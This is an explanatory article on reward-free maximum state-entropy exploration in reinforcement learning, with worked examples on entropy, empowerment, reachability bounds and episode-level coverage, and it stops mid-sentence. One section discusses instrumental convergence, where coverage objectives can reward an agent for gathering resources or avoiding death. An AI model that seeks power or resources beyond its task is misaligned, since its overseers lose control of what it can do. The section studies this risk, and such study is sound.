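# Maximum State-Entropy Exploration: Coverage, Reachability, Control and Resource Gathering

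## Exploring without a reward: states, visits and entropy

Maximum state-entropy exploration trains a reinforcement-learning agent without giving it a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Maximum state-entropy exploration removes the task reward, and the agent instead learns to spread its time as widely and evenly as it can over the environment's possible situations, called states. Researchers use the method mostly to prepare agents for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

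The usual statement of the objective comes from *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), in which Hazan, Kakade and colleagues asked what we might hope an agent can "efficiently learn to do" without a reward signal. They proposed scoring behaviour only by how often it leads to each state. Their main example was the entropy of those visits, which is high when the visits are even, and they gave an algorithm for finding behaviour that comes close to the maximum. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still start from this objective, though they differ over how to compute it.

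### States, policies and visits

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning it also has a reward function. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe the interaction as a loop in which the agent acts and the environment returns a new state and a reward. They distinguish an extrinsic reward, which an expert supplies for a particular task, from an intrinsic reward, such as one based on state entropy, which the agent can compute from its own experience.

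An agent moves around a three-by-three grid with a pillar in the centre cell. The other eight cells form a ring, and each is a state. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has four actions: up, down, left and right. If it tries to move into the outer wall or the pillar, it stays where it is. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A run, usually called a "trajectory" in the literature, is the sequence of states and actions that results when the agent follows a policy.

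Runs in this world never end, so the theory needs a convention for how much later steps count. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, supplies it: the state at time t gets the weight (1 − γ)γ^t. With γ = 0.9 the starting state has weight 0.1, the next state 0.09, and the state at t = 10 about 0.035. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives the state-visitation distribution of a policy π:

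d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the agent is in state s at time t), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The value d(s) is the share of its time that the policy spends in s, averaged over runs. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, offer an equivalent reading. Stop the run after a random number of steps, drawn from a geometric distribution with mean γ/(1 − γ), and d(s) is the probability that the agent is standing in s at that moment. The mean is 9 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99 steps for γ = 0.99, so the discount factor sets how far from the start the measure looks. (Hazan and colleagues print the sum from t = 1, which would make the shares add up to γ and not to 1. The closed form in one of their own lemmas counts the starting state, and later papers do the same.)

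### Entropy and the effective number of states

Shannon entropy turns the visitation distribution into a single number:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) ln d(s), summing over all states.

The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the average surprise. Entropy is zero when the agent is always in the same state and largest when it spends equal time in every state. If the agent visits the eight cells evenly, each has probability 1/8 and surprise ln 8, so the entropy is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. With base-2 logarithms, the same entropy is exactly 3 bits, which means three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the agent's cell.

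Entropy is a poor measure of how many states an agent visits, because for evenly visited states it grows with the logarithm of their number. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, made the same point about species in ecology. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Jost instead took the exponential of the entropy in nats, which gives the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. For an agent, this is the effective number of states, so even visits to eight cells give exp(ln 8) = 8.

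Uneven visits lower the effective number. An agent that spends half its time in the starting cell and divides the rest equally among the other seven has visited all eight, but its effective number is 5.3. Pratticò and colleagues build their method on the sum of the squared shares, whose inverse is 3.5 for the same agent because squaring gives extra weight to the most visited states. Jost argues for the Shannon version because it alone weighs each kind exactly by its frequency, without favouring common or rare ones.

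The table gives worked values for five policies in the ring, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Time in the start cell | Time in the least visited cell | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push against the wall for ever | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Step back and forth between the start and one neighbour | 53% | 0% | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Choose among the four moves at random | 32% | 4.6% | 1.87 | 6.5 |
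| Circle clockwise | 18% | 8.4% | 2.05 | 7.8 |
| Drift away from the start, then stop | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.08 | 8 |

The drifting policy may look like a strange winner, because every run ends with the agent standing still. At each step it leaves the start with probability 7/9, in either direction with equal chance. From the next three cells it moves one cell further away with probability 5/18, 3/18 and 1/18 respectively, and once it reaches the opposite corner it stays there. The even spread exists only in the average over many runs and discounted time, which is what d measures. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) handles the case γ = 1, where every step counts equally, by taking the long-run average. The drifting policy's effective number then falls to 1, and the circling policy's rises to exactly 8. Which policy explores most therefore depends on the discount factor.

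The effective number of states also has no meaning until we define what counts as a state. Jost notes that splitting every kind into two equal halves doubles the effective number. If a lamp in the grid switched on and off at random and the state included the lamp, every policy in the table would score twice as high, including the one that never leaves the corner.

### Mutual information and empowerment

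Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. In symbols, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known. It is zero when the two are independent.

Empowerment applies this to an agent's control over its surroundings. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and the state that follows, taken over every possible way of choosing actions. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) shows why the maximum matters using an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them uniformly, the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats, because it rarely picks the odd action. Its empowerment is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it has two distinct options and could choose the odd action half the time.

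In a deterministic world, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can bring about within its horizon. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe a ten-by-ten maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, from which the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach about 46.

State entropy and empowerment differ even in the ring. State entropy describes where a policy goes, while empowerment, as Salge and colleagues stress, describes what the agent could do from its current state, whether or not it does it. From every cell of the ring, including the corner, the agent can reach either neighbour or stay put, so one-step empowerment is ln 3 everywhere and gives no reason to prefer any cell. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that an agent with high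 empowerment can remain in a fairly small area, provided that it can reach many states there.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes potential from effective empowerment, which helps when comparing trained agents. Potential empowerment is a property of a state, the most information, in bits, that any choice of behaviour could send from that state into the future, while effective empowerment rates a particular set of policies. An agent in a state with high potential empowerment may not have learned to use it. Salge and colleagues also left open how well empowerment, which is computed from nearby moves, shows whether a position is central in the whole environment. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) claims to answer this question with a geometric analysis.

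### Why train an agent with no task

The practical motive for exploring without a reward is that task rewards can be sparse. When an environment gives a reward only at a distant goal, an agent that starts by acting at random may never receive one and so has nothing to learn from. In reward-free pretraining, one response to this problem, the agent first trains without a task reward, then learns tasks that the designers reveal later. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods for the first phase into curiosity, which rewards the agent for meeting what it cannot yet predict; skill discovery; and maximal data coverage, which includes maximizing state entropy.

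In the ring, an even spread of visits gives the best worst-case reward when the reward's location is unknown. If one cell has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the share of time that the policy spends in the rewarded cell. If the designers will choose that cell later, the worst case for each policy is its least visited cell, which gets 4.6% of the time under random moves, 8.4% under circling and 12.5% under drifting. No policy can do better than 12.5%, because eight shares that add up to one cannot all exceed an eighth. Lee and colleagues appeal to a more general result of this kind when they describe state-entropy policies as robust starting points against the worst-case reward. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) recommends its policy for sparse rewards on similar grounds, but with an even spread over state-action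 pairs.

Pretraining can pass on recorded data, a learned representation of states, a model of the environment, or the policy itself. Recorded data helps only if someone can label it afterwards with the new reward. Pratticò and colleagues point out that this often fails, because the agent may observe success only when it reaches the goal. The benefit then has to come from the policy, but a method can discover every state during training and still end with a policy that stays in one corner of the environment.

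They found this pattern in a small environment with a middle room joined by corridors to rooms on either side. Several established reward-free methods visited different regions over the course of training, but individual policies saved during training often concentrated on one region. In two other layouts, a chain of rooms and a maze, the final policy of their own method, ROVER, covered the whole space with roughly a tenth of the samples ROVER had needed when learning from scratch. The team designed these environments, which have discrete actions and simple layouts, to expose this failure, so the result provides little evidence about performance at scale.

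### Having something and keeping it

People who study power-seeking approach the same objective from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain subgoals help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts acquiring resources among these subgoals, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in certain environments most reward functions favour keeping options open. An agent trained for coverage has no further goal for which resources could be useful. But many states lie behind a locked door, require a tool, or can be reached only by an agent that is still alive, so an agent rewarded for reaching many states may also be rewarded for gaining the means to reach them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) gives a small example from Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps both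 an agent trying to finish the game and one that is only maximizing curiosity.

Resource gathering here means obtaining items, tools or positions that expand what the agent can later do or reach. Salge and colleagues open their account of empowerment with the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. But ownership lasts, and an agent may only briefly visit a state in which it has an item.

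Suppose one of the ring's eight cells contains a key, which the agent can pick up and put down anywhere, and the state records where the key is. The agent can be in any of the eight cells, and the key can be in any of them or in the agent's hand, which makes 72 states. An agent that visits all 72 equally often has to keep picking up the key to move it to every cell, but it carries the key in only eight of the states, or one-ninth of the time. Coverage alone therefore rewards handling the key far more than keeping it. If the key also opens cells that the agent can occupy only while carrying it, each of those cells adds a state with the key in hand and none without, so the agent carries the key for a larger share of the time.

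## What maximum state entropy says about the states an agent can reach

The ring in the previous section had eight cells, so it was easy to see how close each policy came to an even spread. In most environments, the designers do not know how many states the agent can reach and have only the entropy of the policy they trained. That entropy sets a lower limit on the number of reachable states. The limit is usually below the true number because the environment's dynamics often prevent the agent from visiting all states equally.

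### An upper limit on entropy

A state is reachable if some policy has a nonzero probability of visiting it from the starting state. If there are N reachable states, then H(d) ≤ ln N for every policy, with equality only if the policy visits all N states equally often.

The proof compares d with the uniform distribution u, which gives each reachable state the share 1/N. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far d lies from u:

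KL(d‖u) = Σ d(s) ln(d(s)/u(s)), summing over the states with d(s) > 0.

Substituting u(s) = 1/N turns each logarithm into ln N + ln d(s). The shares add up to one, so

KL(d‖u) = ln N − H(d).

The bound follows if the divergence cannot be negative. For every positive x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = 1/(N·d(s)), multiplying by d(s), and summing over the M states that the policy visits gives −KL(d‖u) ≤ M/N − 1, which is at most zero because M cannot exceed N. The divergence is zero only if d(s) = 1/N for all N states. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the same identity to find strategies that keep a system's state distribution concentrated.

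Taking exponentials of both sides of the identity gives effective number = N × exp(−KL). If a policy has an effective number of 4.37, the agent can therefore reach at least five states. A low effective number does not imply that few states are reachable, since an agent that stays in one state has an effective number of 1 however large the world is.

### The flow constraints

A policy can fall short of ln N because it is badly trained or because no policy could do better. To tell these apart we need to know which visitation distributions are possible. Write d(s, a) for the share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a, and d₀ for the distribution over starting states. Hazan and colleagues give the condition that every policy's shares must satisfy in each state s:

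Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′.

The left side is the time the agent spends in s. The right side adds the weight of runs that start in s to the discounted flow into s from every state, including s itself. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the shares produced by some policy, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for s gives that policy's action probabilities in s. A policy that remembers its whole history has no advantage, because a memoryless policy can always produce the same shares.

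The equations are linear, so the possible distributions form a convex set, meaning that if d₁ and d₂ satisfy the equations, so does any weighted average of the two. The agent can produce that average by tossing a weighted coin before each run and following either the policy for d₁ or the policy for d₂ until the run ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the set as a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. An appendix to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that the long-run shares at γ = 1 also form a polytope.

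Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state can lower the entropy of the end states they reach. Hazan and colleagues prove this with a six-state example. The agent moves left or right twice, and left-then-right leads to the same place as right-then-left, so there are three end states. One policy first goes left with probability 2/3. After a left move it goes left or right with equal probability, and after a right move it always goes right, so it reaches each end state with probability 1/3. Its mirror image also reaches each with probability 1/3, but the average of the two policies reaches them with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8.

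Convexity implies that a policy that exactly maximizes state entropy visits every reachable state, though it may visit some of them very rarely. Suppose it missed one, and some other policy gave that state a share δ of its visits. If the agent followed the other policy in a small fraction ε of its runs, the missing state would add εδ·ln(1/(εδ)) to the entropy. The entropy from the states already visited would change only in proportion to ε. Because of the logarithm, the gain would exceed any loss for small enough ε, so the original policy could not have had the highest possible entropy.

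### Five reachable states, 4.37 effective ones

An agent starts in s0 and can go to A or s1. From s1 it can go to B or C. Once it enters A, B or C, it stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.9, and p is the probability that the agent goes to A.

Nothing flows into s0, so d(s0) = 0.1 under every policy. The flow constraint for s1 gives d(s1) = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.09(1 − p). A receives flow from s0 and from itself, so d(A) = 0.9 × (0.1p + d(A)), which solves to d(A) = 0.9p. Similarly, B and C together get 0.81(1 − p), divided in whatever proportion the agent chooses at s1.

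An even split between B and C is best. The best value of p, the probability of going to A, depends on how the agent spends its time after leaving s0. If it goes to A, it spends that time in one state. If it goes to s1, it spends 10% of that time in s1 and 45% in each of B and C, which gives an effective number of states of 2.58. The entropy of the time after s0 is then the entropy of the choice between A and s1 plus (1 − p) ln 2.58. Setting its derivative to zero gives (1 − p)/p = 2.58, so the agent should choose each branch in proportion to its effective number of states, with p = 1/3.58, or about 0.28.

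| State | Random actions | Maximum entropy | Most that any policy can give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| s1 | 4.5% | 6.5% | 9% |
| A | 45% | 25.1% | 90% |
| B | 20.25% | 29.2% | 81% |
| C | 20.25% | 29.2% | 81% |
| Effective number of states | 3.96 | 4.37 | |

Random actions already reach all five states, but the effective number of states is 3.96 because half the runs end in A. Training can raise it to 4.37 by correcting this, and no policy can do better. With an even spread, the agent would spend 40% of its time in the two passage states, s0 and s1. Under the best policy it spends 16.5% of its time there, and no policy can exceed 19%. This shortfall accounts for 0.130 of the 0.136 nats by which the optimal entropy falls below ln 5. Sending every run through s1 would raise the share to 19%, but the agent would then never reach A, and the effective number would drop to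 3.25.

The discount factor changes the score but not which states the agent can reach. The best effective number is 4.87 at γ = 0.8 and 3.24 at γ = 0.99. It approaches 3 as γ approaches 1, because the agent then spends a vanishing share of its time in the passages. No value of γ gives 5, which would require each state to have a one-fifth share. The share of s0 is 1 − γ, which equals one-fifth only at γ = 0.8, and s1 can then get at most 16%.

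### Rényi entropies and rare states

Shannon entropy is one member of a family that Alfréd Rényi defined. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α(d) = (1/(1 − α)) · ln Σ d(s)^α.

As α approaches 1, Rényi entropy becomes Shannon entropy. At order 0, every visited state contributes 1 to the sum, however small its share, so the exponential of the entropy is the number of states visited. At order 2, the exponential is the inverse of the sum of squared shares, which the ROVER method of Pratticò and colleagues is based on.

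The order of the Rényi entropy determines how much reward the agent gets for visiting a rare state. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) derives a training rule that works like ordinary reinforcement learning with an intrinsic reward of d^(α−1) for orders between 0 and 1, and −ln d at order 1. Only the comparison within each row of the table matters, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

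| Order α | Reward for a state with a 10% share | With a 1% share | With a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.9 | 63 | 3,981 |

The reward for reaching the rarest of these states is four times the reward for reaching the most common one at order 1, and about 500 times at order 0.1.

Order 0 measures reachability exactly, since its highest value is ln N whatever the dynamics. But it gives a learner almost no guidance. In the five-state world, every policy that mixes its actions scores 5, including one that goes to A once in a million runs. An order slightly above 0 breaks these ties in favour of the policy with the highest average of ln d(s) over the reachable states. In the five-state world, that policy goes to A with probability 1/4, because A is one of four equally weighted states beyond s0. Hazan and colleagues had suggested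 an equivalent objective as possibly "more aggressive" than entropy in forcing even coverage. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that once the average is within an error of order 1/N of its maximum, no policy visits any state more than 4N times as often as the learned one.

Zhang and colleagues proved a related guarantee for orders between 0 and 1, with entropy taken over pairs of states and actions at each step of an episode. If some policy reaches a pair with probability δ, the entropy-maximizing policy reaches it with probability at least δ^(1/(1−α))/n, where n is the number of pairs. For δ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.006 at order 0.1, 0.0001 at order 0.5 and 10⁻²⁰ at order 0.9. At order 1, the proof gives no guarantee. The number of recorded episodes that suffices for planning later tasks to accuracy ε also rises with the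 order, from roughly (1/ε)² near order 0 to (1/ε)³ at order 0.5 and (1/ε)¹¹ at order 0.9. These are upper limits, so they do not prove that Shannon entropy needs that much data.

A small example in the same paper, with two states and two actions, does show Shannon entropy doing worse. In the first state, one action always keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the second state only 10% of the time. The Shannon policy chooses the second action with probability 0.58, and the order-0.1 policy with probability 0.71. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the Shannon policy would need 88 independent samples, on average, to record every state-action pair at least once, compared with 47 for order 0.5 and 39 for order 0.1. The best possible average is 32. In a search through about 100,000 environments of this size, they found none in which Shannon entropy beat order 0.1. The results with neural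 networks were less consistent. In a gridworld of connected rooms, order 0.5 outperformed order 1, but order 0 was less stable and slightly worse.

### Where high entropy and reachability come apart

A lower order cannot make the agent stay in a state that it has to leave. In the five-state world, s0 gets 10% and s1 at most 9% under any objective. Suppose instead that the agent starts at one end of an endless corridor and can step forward, step back or wait. It can reach infinitely many cells, yet at γ = 0.9 its effective number cannot exceed 25.8. After t steps it is at most t cells from the start, so its average position is at most 9. The geometric distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over the cells with that average, and the agent produces it by always walking forward. At γ = 0.99 the limit rises to about 270.

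*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* argues for replacing discounted visits with the long-run share of time spent in each state, because discounting limits the timescale to about 1/(1 − γ) steps. This suits worlds where the agent can always return to states it has left, as the paper's theory assumes. In the paper's gridworlds, absorbing states send the agent back to the start. But in the five-state world, the agent can't return to the passages once it leaves them, so their long-run shares are zero.

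Permanent traps have the opposite problem, because the agent can stay in them without effort. State entropy gives a pit with no way out the same credit as a room with several doors if the agent spends equal time in each. The best policy in the five-state world ends every run in a trap within two steps, after visiting only two or three states. If A stood for a broken robot, this policy would break the robot in 28% of its runs. In the bound ln N, N is the number of states the agent can reach from the start, but an agent that has entered A can reach only A.

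The definition of reachability also includes states that the agent reaches only by luck. In the three-state world of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), for example, a fair random draw determines the final state under every entropy-maximizing policy. Jin and colleagues describe a world of five states in which one state can be reached with probability at most one in a million and another can't be reached at all. The one-in-a-million state raises N from 3 to 4 but can add only about 0.00001 nats to the entropy. To handle such states, Jin and colleagues set a threshold δ and ignore any state that no policy reaches with at least that probability.

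Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, avoid the problem by making coverage relative. Their objective compares how often a set of policies visits each state with how often any other single policy does, and averages the ratio over that other policy's visits. A state that is hard for every policy to reach then needs few visits. By that standard, the entropy maximizer in the five-state world gives s1 72% of the most it could get and A only 28%, although it visits A nearly four times as often. In one of their experiments, an entropy-maximizing baseline reached fewer states but still had higher entropy. This can happen when the agent that reaches fewer states divides its time more evenly. For example, an agent that spends half its time in one state and splits the rest evenly among nine others has an effective number of states of 6, while an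 agent that divides its time evenly among eight has 8.

A fixed episode length changes N, since a state 51 moves away is unreachable in an episode of 50. The flow constraints then apply step by step, with the flow out of one step equal to the flow into the next. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) therefore sums a separate entropy for each step. Applied to the states of the five-state world over three steps, this sum cannot exceed ln 1 + ln 2 + ln 3, or 1.79, because one state is possible at the first step, two at the second and three at the third. The best policy reaches 1.76. It goes to A with probability 0.41 instead of 0.28, because the second step's entropy depends only on the split between s1 and A, and the sum does not reward visiting s1 as a different state from B and C.

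The limit is tighter for a single episode, because an agent that takes L steps can see at most L different states. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models acting over many turns. It shows that the entropy of an episode with D repeated observations lies between ln L − ((D + 1)/L)·ln(D + 1) and ln(L − D). An episode of 50 observations with 10 repeats therefore has an effective number between 29.5 and 40, regardless of how many states the environment has.

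## Choosing what to spread out: actions, states or single episodes

The bounds in the previous section concern the entropy of state visits averaged over many runs. Other objectives use the entropy of the agent's actions, of the states it visits within one episode, or of the states it will visit later. These objectives can favour opposite behaviour in the same environment.

### Action entropy and soft actor-critic

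Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed their algorithm for agents that do have a task. The agent maximizes the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [r(s_t, a_t) + α · H(π(·|s_t))], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here r is the task reward and H(π(·|s)) is the action entropy, which measures how random the policy's choice of action is in state s. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action there, and ln 2 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. The temperature α sets how much reward a nat of action entropy is worth. As α falls to zero, the objective reduces to maximizing reward alone.

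The randomness helps the agent learn the task. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), Haarnoja and colleagues use it for stability and exploration, so that the agent keeps trying alternatives and does not settle early on one action. They reported better results than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, with little variation between random seeds. Soft actor-critic is still in use. Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, present it as a practical way to favour high-reward behaviour while keeping some randomness.

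The state-entropy objective, by contrast, is meant for the period before anyone has chosen a task.

### A line that resets

Suppose 100 states are arranged in a row. From each state the agent can advance to the next or return to the first, except that from the last state it can only return. An agent that chooses at random spends half its time in the first state, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The entropy of these shares is 2 bits, so the effective number of states is 4. The table uses long-run shares of time to compare this agent with others that advance more often.

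| Probability of advancing | Action entropy per step (nats) | Effective number of states | Chance of reaching the end before a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.0 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 25.8 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 96 | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The agent that always advances visits all 100 states equally and has no action entropy. Without a task reward, soft actor-critic's objective favours random choice (the top row of the table), and the state-entropy objective favours always advancing (the bottom row). If there is a reward at the end of the line, always advancing collects it once every 100 steps, while random choice earns an entropy bonus of 0.69α per step. The reward must therefore exceed about 69α before always advancing scores higher under soft actor-critic's objective.

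Random actions spread an agent out in some worlds, such as the ring of eight cells, where random moves gave an effective number of 6.5. Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, prove that the two goals coincide when the agent is fully controllable, meaning that for any path through the state space, some policy can take the agent along it. They also prove that maximizing action entropy does not always maximize the variety of state transitions.

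To show the practical consequences, they trained agents to move a point mass to a goal, and gradually weakened the effect of actions on sideways movement. Soft actor-critic succeeded at full strength but failed when the effect was reduced to a thousandth, although the reward increased steadily as the mass approached the goal. Their own method, which randomizes sequences of states, succeeded throughout. They designed the task to expose this weakness, so it does not show how often the weakness matters in other tasks.

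### Many episodes or one

The state-entropy objective averages visits over episodes before taking the entropy, so an agent can maximize it even if each episode covers only some of the states. Suppose a doorway leads to two rooms of 50 states each. A circuit of either room takes 50 steps and ends back at the doorway, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The table ignores the doorway.

| Behaviour | Effective number over many episodes | Effective number within one episode |
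|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin once and stay in that room | 100 | 50 |
| Toss a coin at each visit to the doorway | 100 | 71 |
| Visit one room, then the other | 100 | 100 |

The share of time that the agent spends in each state during episode h is d_h. The middle column comes from H(average of d_h), and the right-hand column from the average of H(d_h). The average of the entropies never exceeds the entropy of the average. The gap is the mutual information between the episode and the state, or how much we learn about the agent's state from knowing which episode it is in. For the agent that tosses once, the gap is ln 2, or one bit.

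How much this matters depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If one of the 100 states hides a reward, the agent that tosses once per episode misses it in half of its episodes. After ten episodes with separate tosses, the chance that it has never found the reward is about 0.1%, but a robot with a single attempt would still miss it half the time.

Repeating episodes doesn't help if the task requires visiting both rooms in the same episode. Suppose a chest in the right-hand room opens only with a key from the left-hand room, and everything resets between episodes. If the designers define the state as only the agent's position, the agent that tosses once gets the highest possible entropy but never opens the chest.

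### Why memory helps within an episode

The flow constraints in the previous section imply that memory gives no advantage for visits averaged over runs. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that it does give one when the objective is the average entropy of single episodes. A memoryless policy has to treat every arrival at the doorway alike, so the best it can do is toss a coin. A policy that remembers where it has been can go left first and right second. (Mutti and colleagues, whose two-room example this adapts, give equal probability to the left room twice, the right room twice and one visit to each. With fair, independent tosses, one visit to each is twice as likely as either of the others.)

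In this example, the agent would only need to know the step number, because it could go left at step 0 and right at step 50. But if chance affects how long each circuit takes, the agent can no longer work out from the step number which room it has visited, so it needs to remember the states it has visited.

Mutti and colleagues prove that memory is enough by treating each possible history as a state in a larger decision process. The agent receives one reward, at the end, equal to the entropy of the episode's visits. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so it always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. In the original problem, that policy uses memory and achieves the highest possible single-episode entropy. A memoryless policy falls short of this maximum whenever it has to randomize to compensate for not knowing its history.

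The larger process is too big to solve except in tiny worlds. With 3 states and 9 steps there are up to 19,683 histories, and with 100 states and 100 steps there are up to 10²⁰⁰. Mutti and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They tested two worlds of three states, with episodes of 9 and 10 steps, and the policy with memory scored higher in both. In one world, remembering just the previous state was enough. In the other, a chain in which moves may fail, policies that remembered less than the whole episode reached lower entropy.

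Jain, Lehnert and colleagues (2023) propose an approximate method, ηψ-Learning, in *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations*. It records how often the agent has visited each state so far in the episode (η). A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, predicts the state visits that will follow each available action (ψ). The agent adds η to each prediction and takes the action whose total has the highest entropy.

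In small chains and grids, ηψ-Learning's single-episode entropy was 20–50% higher than that of the memoryless method of Hazan and colleagues. A 20% rise from 2.5 to 3 nats, for example, increases the effective number of states from about 12 to 20. In the layouts with two and four rooms, the memoryless agent visited 50–60% of the states in an episode. On two simulated robot arms, the fingertip covered close to 90% of the locations under ηψ-Learning, compared with about 50% on one arm and 40% on the other under the older method. All comparisons used five random seeds.

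The comparison favours ηψ-Learning, because Hazan and colleagues designed their method for averages over many episodes, while Jain and colleagues scored it on a single episode. ηψ-Learning also uses the entropy of the expected future visits, which can overstate the variety within an episode when the environment is random. If a gust of wind blows the agent into one of two rooms, the expected visits include both rooms, although the agent will see only one.

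### The entropy of what lies ahead

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, reward the agent at every step for the variety of what it is about to visit. For an agent that takes action a in state s, the distribution of future states is

d(s̄|s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(Δ−1) · P(the agent is in s̄ after Δ more steps), summing over Δ = 1, 2, 3, …

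The intrinsic reward is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution of future states from a target distribution. If the target is uniform over N states, the reward equals the entropy of the future-state distribution minus ln N, so it reaches its maximum of zero when that distribution is uniform. Designers can also replace states with features they choose, such as the agent's position.

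An agent can learn this distribution from recorded steps. With γ = 0.9, the prediction for the current state and action gives 10% weight to the next state and 90% to the prediction made from that next state. Each full round of updates cuts the error by at least 10%, so the predictions converge. The agent can therefore reuse steps recorded under older policies, while most methods for state entropy in large environments need fresh episodes after nearly every policy change. In practice, Bolland and colleagues leave out some of the correction for the older policies, so the predictions partly reflect past behaviour.

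They also prove that the average reward under this objective is at most the standard objective's score, which is based on visits over many episodes, plus a correction. (The theorem counts state-action pairs, but the same argument works for states.) Averaging the future distributions over all the moments in a run gives a distribution d̃, whose entropy is at least the average entropy of those future distributions. The standard objective uses the visitation distribution d instead, and the correction grows with the divergence of d from d̃. The two differ because d̃ gives no weight to the starting moment and more weight to later steps. At γ = 0.9, the average step is 9 under d and 19 under d̃.

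The first version of the result, in Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, had no correction. The result needs one, for example, when an agent always starts in the same state and then jumps to a uniformly random state at every step. Its future states are always uniformly distributed, but d still gives extra weight to the starting state. The bound is therefore a good guide only when the starting state has little influence.

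Maximizing future entropy can reduce variety across episodes. In the five-state world of the previous section, it sends every episode to s1 and none to A, because more states can be reached from s1.

Bolland and colleagues tested the trade-off in Minigrid, a set of small grid mazes, with three versions of soft actor-critic. One rewarded the entropy of actions, one the entropy of positions over many episodes, and one the entropy of future positions. When starting positions were random, all three often had similar entropy across episodes, because even a random policy ends up spread out. In harder environments, the version that rewarded entropy across episodes scored highest on that measure. The version that rewarded the entropy of future positions scored almost as high and learned much faster, while the version that rewarded action entropy did poorly.

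Future entropy was usually best within episodes, though the version trained on many episodes caught up by the end of training and sometimes slightly passed it. The paper's March preprint ranked future entropy first in every environment, but the published version ranks it first "most often". When Bolland and colleagues added task rewards, most methods performed about equally well.

Their measure of variety within an episode is also more lenient than Mutti and colleagues' measure. It fixes the initial state and averages over everything that could follow, including the policy's random choices. An agent that always started at the same doorway and chose between two rooms by a single coin toss would get the maximum score, although each episode would cover only one room.

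### Occupying paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a theory of behaviour in which reward is a means and not the goal. Their maximum occupancy principle holds that agents act to keep as many future paths of actions and states open as possible. The value of a state is the expected sum of

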